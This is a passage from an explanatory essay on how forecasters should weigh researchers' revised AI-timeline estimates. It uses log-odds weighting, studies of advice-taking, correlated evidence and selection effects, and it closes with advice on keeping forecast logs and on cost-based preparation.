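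If only the researcher's number changes, the first term stays the same, and the forecaster's log-odds move by w times the change in the researcher's. In ordinary odds:

new odds = old odds × (researcher's new odds ÷ researcher's old odds)^w

The revision therefore moves the forecast in proportion to the weight the forecaster already gave the researcher. The factor with the exponent is the likelihood ratio the forecaster assigns to the announcement. If a researcher has said 55% for years, repeating it does not change the forecast, because the forecast already includes that number.

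Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of being reached by a certain date, and a researcher raises their own estimate for the same milestone and date from 15% to 55%. The researcher's odds have risen 6.9-fold, from 0.18 to 1.22. The table shows the forecaster's new probability for several weights, as well as the results for forecasters who started at 5% or 50%.

| Weight on the researcher | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
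|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 35% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 49% | 79% |
| 1 | 27% | 63% | 87% |

### Choosing the weight

There is no formula for the weights, so forecasters have to use judgement. A weight of 0 is right if the forecaster has already counted all the evidence behind the revision and has no reason to think the researcher interprets it better. In that case, the forecast stays at 20%, however famous the researcher is.

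A weight of 0.2, which raises the forecast to 27%, suits a researcher who is one of about five equally reliable sources. The other four might be the forecaster's own model, the Metaculus crowd, a survey and a second researcher. Using a handful of sources has some experimental support. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that averaging a small group of chosen judges does at least as well as averaging the whole crowd under a wide range of conditions, although people dislike averaging and prefer to follow one expert.

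A weight of 0.7 requires private evidence and a strong source, such as someone who has measured unreleased models and has predicted earlier measurements well. This weight raises the forecast to 49%, and it is below 1 to allow for misreading, exaggeration and whatever the researcher gains from the announcement. A forecaster who trusted the private evidence completely would use a weight of 1 and rightly reach 63%, above the researcher's own 55%, because the forecaster started higher and accepted the same new evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* has a similar example, in which two experts start at 10% and each finds independent evidence that alone justifies 25%. Someone who learns of both findings should go to 50%.

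Small errors in the weight change the result only slightly. Using 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2 gives 23% or 31%, and using 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7 gives 44% or 54%. The larger uncertainty is usually whether the researcher has private evidence (a weight of 0.7) or doesn't (0.2). If the forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, averaging their results gives 38%.

This calculation assumes that the forecaster hasn't yet counted any of the evidence behind the researcher's move. Suppose instead that reading a public report had already moved the forecaster from 12% to 20%, multiplying the odds by 1.8. If the researcher's 6.9-fold rise in odds includes the effect of the same report, the forecaster should divide 6.9 by 1.8 before applying the weight, which leaves 3.8. With a weight of 0.2 the forecast then goes to 25% instead of 27%, and with a weight of 0.7 it goes to 39% instead of 49%.

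A forecaster can also check whether they really gave a researcher's view the weight they claim. Suppose the forecaster was at 20%, the researcher was at 15%, and the claimed weight is 0.7. If the forecast was an average in log odds, everything else must have pointed to about 36%. If the forecaster doesn't recognize that figure, the researcher's old number was probably never in the forecast, and the forecaster should average 20% directly with the researcher's new 55%. A weight of 0.7 on the researcher then gives 43%.

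### The case for averaging probabilities

The main objection to log-odds averaging is that it can give inconsistent probabilities. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Averaging probabilities gives each event a third, and is also the right method when one expert has all the useful information but nobody knows which one.

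The other complaint is that one unreliable person can have an enormous effect. If a researcher goes from 0.1% to 10%, their odds rise 111-fold. With a weight of 0.2, the formula then moves a forecaster from 20% to 39%, although the researcher still thinks the milestone less likely than the forecaster did at the start. Averaging probabilities would add only two points. A researcher who once said 0.1% probably just meant "no" and hadn't considered the exact number, so a forecaster should replace it with something like 2% or 3% before doing the arithmetic.

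In tests, averaging log-odds usually does a little better than averaging probabilities. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. In a comparison on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130 and averaging probabilities 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved those scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a bigger gain than switching from probabilities to log-odds. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice for combining the predictions of machine-learning models and found that the best method depends on the situation.

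The choice makes little difference in the worked example. Averaging probabilities adds 0.2 or 0.7 of the researcher's 40-point rise, which gives 28% or 48% instead of 27% or 49%.

### How much weight people give to advice

Experiments mostly find that people move too little toward advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them another student's answer to each question and let them revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, they moved 27% of the way to the other student's answer, a "weight of advice" of 0.27. The best weights, calculated afterwards from the true dates, averaged 0.44.

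Even so, the students got most of the benefit. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3% to 6%. Yaniv concluded that considering a second opinion matters more than weighting it exactly.

In a further experiment with 48 people, he varied how far the advice was from their own answers. The more knowledgeable half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable half showed no such pattern. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports that people who saw two, four or eight opinions also heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own. However, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* concludes that the relationship between distance and weight is more complex than earlier work had assumed.

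The average weight people give to advice can also combine very different reactions. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of individual weights were 0.3 or less and 22% were 0.7 or more. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2009 that people picked one of the two estimates in almost half of cases and averaged them in about a fifth. Averaging is usually better. If two people's errors are independent and unbiased, the average is more accurate than the better person's estimate unless the other person's error variance is more than three times as large. By that standard, a forecaster should adopt a researcher's number outright only when the researcher is much more accurate than the forecaster.

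None of this shows that people give famous AI researchers too little weight, because Yaniv's advisers were other students who had answered independently and were about as accurate as the people they advised. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. With neutral descriptions, the average weight was 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones.

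AI timelines are very uncertain, and a Turing Award suggests that a researcher's advice is good. So onlookers may well give a celebrated researcher's view more than half the weight, which is too much if they have read the same reports as the researcher. Bailey and colleagues also say that the perceived accuracy of advice predicted how much weight people gave it, but its actual accuracy did not. That comparison is weak, because they could establish actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of their main model.

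In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) agree that giving advice more weight would improve people's best guesses, but they study how taking advice makes overconfidence worse. Someone who raises the chance of a milestone by 2028 from 20% to 27% has learned little about how long it might take if it isn't reached by then, so they should probably keep most of the probability they had given to the 2040s and later.

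### Meeting a peer halfway

Philosophers have debated how a reasonable person should respond when an equally good judge reaches a different answer from the same evidence. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. It seems wrong for either to stay confident, and on the "equal weight" view, they should treat the two answers as equally likely to be right. The natural equivalent for probabilities is to average them. If a forecaster at 20% and a researcher at 55% averaged their log-odds, both would move to about 36%.

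The argument for this is that the forecaster has no neutral reason to think the researcher is the one who is wrong. Over many such disagreements between equals, each will be right about half the time. Saying "my reasoning supports 20%" doesn't help, since the researcher can say the same about 55%.

Thomas Kelly and others object that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and the researcher reached 55% by misreading a graph. Under the equal weight view, a forecaster who reasoned correctly has to give up the right answer, even though only the researcher made a mistake. Defenders reply that the forecaster can't tell from their own reasoning alone which of them made it. But a forecaster who finds the misread graph has a specific reason to reject the researcher's answer, one that doesn't depend on who holds it.

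The objection is convincing for someone who has checked the argument and much less so for someone who merely dislikes the conclusion. Choosing how much weight to give a researcher before learning the new number is a useful safeguard. Otherwise a forecaster can discount anyone who disagrees, as Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants may have done with advice far from their own estimates. Sometimes, though, a large gap is a good reason for doubt. If one of Christensen's diners announced a share larger than the whole bill, the other wouldn't need to move halfway toward that figure.

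Few forecasters have exactly the same expertise as the researchers they read. A researcher may know far more about the systems but be no better at predicting when milestones will be reached, so giving the whole forecast a single weight is a compromise.

### Counting shared evidence once

When several people revise together, their agreement seems to call for a larger update. How much larger depends on how far their errors overlap. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

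effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.8 can arise if 80% of the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all used. Averaging more people's forecasts reduces the effect of their individual misreadings but not the error from the shared source, so even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1.25 independent forecasters.

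Many people reconsidered their timelines in November 2026, which Mowshowitz presents as a response to METR's report. The table below traces five of their timelines.

| Who moved | Apparent basis | What it adds for someone who has read METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | METR's report | Extrapolations to a date |
| Davidson | METR's report | Analysis of the feedback loop |
| Christiano | Recent events, perhaps including private evidence | Possibly a good deal, but outsiders can't check it |
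| Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030 | Unclear, but he had just interviewed Christiano | Little |
| Häggström | Recent events and Christiano's interview | Almost nothing |

The overlap is greater than the table shows, because the AI Futures Project also used one of Davidson's models. Häggström was already shortening his timelines before the interview. If Christiano was reacting to some of the same events, Häggström counted some evidence twice when he shortened them further.

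Suppose each of the five revisions has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. A forecaster at 20% who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 32 and arrive at 89%. With a correlation of 0.8, the five provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent revisions, so the combined ratio is 2.3 and the forecast should be 36%. With a correlation of 0.5, it should be 44%. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but any plausible value gives a result far below 89%. For someone who had already updated on the report, even 36% is too high.

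A forecaster can count METR's report once, in full, and then ask what each of the five people would have said without it. Only Christiano might have important evidence that the report's readers lack, so only he might deserve a separate weight.

### Revisions that make the news and those that don't

Dramatic revisions also reach the public because they are dramatic. Suppose there are 30 prominent AI researchers, and each has a 5% chance in any year of announcing a dramatic revision for no good reason. The chance that at least one does so is:

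1 − 0.95^30 = 79%

Even if nothing has happened, there is a 79% chance that at least one prominent researcher will make a dramatic revision in a given year. Suppose each researcher's chance of making one would be 30% if the milestone were close. At least one revision would then be almost certain, but the likelihood ratio for "some prominent researcher made a dramatic revision" would be only about 1 / 0.79, or 1.3. That would raise a forecaster's probability that the milestone is close from 20% to 24%.

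If the forecaster had picked one researcher in advance and that person revised, the ratio would be 30% / 5%, or 6, and the forecast would rise to 60%. The announcement might be word for word the same in both cases, but in the first case the forecaster would have heard about whichever of the 30 researchers happened to revise.

The number of people who revise is more informative than the fact that someone did. If each of the 30 researchers independently had a 5% chance of revising in a given year, five or more would revise in the same year less than 2% of the time. A cluster that large suggests that something prompted the revisions, but not necessarily good evidence, because a single report or a change of fashion can move many people at once.

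A watch list helps to correct for this. The forecaster names some researchers in advance and records what each one says, even if they say nothing. Suppose that after a new report, two of the five researchers on the list shorten their timelines and three don't. The forecaster thinks each would do so with 60% probability if the milestone were close and 20% if it weren't. The two revisions alone give a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 = 9, which would raise the forecast from 20% to 69%. Each of the other three has a ratio of 40% / 80%, or 0.5, which brings the combined ratio down to 1.1 and the forecast to 22%. Silence is weaker evidence than this if researchers are slow to publish their views, and the calculation assumes that the five judged independently, but leaving out the other three would still be a serious error.

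Forecasters should weigh revisions to later dates the same way. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the new model projected less acceleration from AI before that point. Anyone who gave the group's November 2026 revision a weight of 0.2 should have given the December 2025 revision a similar weight.

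A forecast that follows a researcher's upward revisions but ignores the downward ones can only rise. Suppose a researcher goes from 55% to 30%, back to 55%, down to 30% and back to 55% again. A forecaster who starts at 20% and applies a weight of 0.2, in log odds, to only the upward revisions will end at 28%, although the researcher is back at 55%.

### Signs of moving too far or too little

Forecasters who have moved too far often can't name the evidence that moved them. A good test is to imagine that the researcher withdraws the revision because of a mistake in the analysis. If the forecaster would keep the higher number anyway, it probably has some other source, such as that week's mood. Another warning sign is a forecast that rises again with each interview, article and reaction to the same report. A forecast that has moved beyond the researcher's own without independent evidence is also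 suspect.

Moving too little is harder to notice because nothing happens. A forecaster who reads a dozen serious announcements in a year and gives each a weight of 0 is claiming to have already known everything those researchers knew. Not moving is better justified when the forecaster has a written record of having counted the evidence earlier. Without one, people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that the news was no surprise. It's also a bad sign if the forecaster began to doubt the researcher only after hearing the new estimate.

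Repeated surprises are a more reliable guide to how far to move than either kind of introspection. If benchmark scores, revenue and new models keep exceeding the forecaster's expectations, the forecast has probably been moving too slowly, and if they keep falling short, it has probably been moving too fast.

### Keeping a forecast log

To find such patterns, a forecaster needs to log the reason for each change as well as the numbers. The next table shows a possible entry for the forecaster who had already moved from 12% to 20% in response to a public report.

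| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the milestone arrive by the end of 2028? |
| Before | 20% |
| Announcement | Researcher moved from 15% to 55%, same milestone, no conditions |
| Already counted | Public report, which multiplied the odds by 1.8 |
| What is new | The researcher's reading of the report |
| Weight | 0.2 |
| After | 25% |
| Indicator | Next leading model scores on or above the faster trend by 31 March |
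| Review date | 1 April |

The forecaster also needs to assign probabilities to the indicator. Suppose the forecaster gives the model a 70% chance of reaching the faster trend if the milestone will arrive on time, and a 30% chance if it won't. A success then raises the forecast from 25% to about 44%, and a failure lowers it to 12.5%. Writing these numbers down in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure in April.

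Cotra set a good example with her January 2026 forecast of AI's time horizon, because she gave reasons readers could check. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. By March, readers could see that she had allowed for faster growth, but not nearly enough.

She returned to the forecast ten months early because a new model had surprised her. That was sensible, but a forecaster who reviews only after surprises will rarely do so when progress gradually falls short of expectations. Reviewing on fixed dates avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project planned in April to update its forecasts every quarter, although other work delayed its second-quarter update until August.

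Indicators also have to stay measurable until the review, which Kinniment and colleagues say is a growing problem. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved can't show whether progress has sped up. Two alternatives are revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers), both used in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. The update tracked how fast uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles, so going from 1.2 to 1.4 counts as a doubling. Revenue is easier to verify, but uplift is more relevant to when AI will automate research.

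If the log includes "before" and "after" probabilities for each indicator, and not only for the distant milestone, the forecaster can compare their Brier scores after a few dozen indicators have resolved. The forecaster can then recalculate the "after" probabilities with other weights and see which weight would have scored best, much as Yaniv did with the dates. It's best to score everyone on the same fixed days, because otherwise someone who updates daily will look better than someone with equal judgement who updates monthly. The best-scoring weight will be a rough estimate, and a researcher who deserves a weight of 0.5 on next spring's benchmarks may deserve much less on a date for superintelligence.

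### Preparing for an early date

What to do depends on costs as well as probabilities, so serious possible consequences are not a reason to resist a small update, as people sometimes do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if the milestone arrives by 2028. It is worth buying at any probability above 10%, so a forecaster at 20% should already have bought it, and moving to 27% or 49% changes nothing. If another precaution costs $4 million and would prevent the same loss, it is worth buying only above 40%, so a weight of 0.7, which moves the forecaster to 49%, would justify it, while a weight of 0.2, which moves them to 27%, would not.

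Mowshowitz recommends preparing for superintelligence in 2027 even though he thinks it probably won't arrive that year. He rejects both plans that assume more time and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later. An organisation could follow that advice by tightening its security now and signing leases it can renew in 2029.
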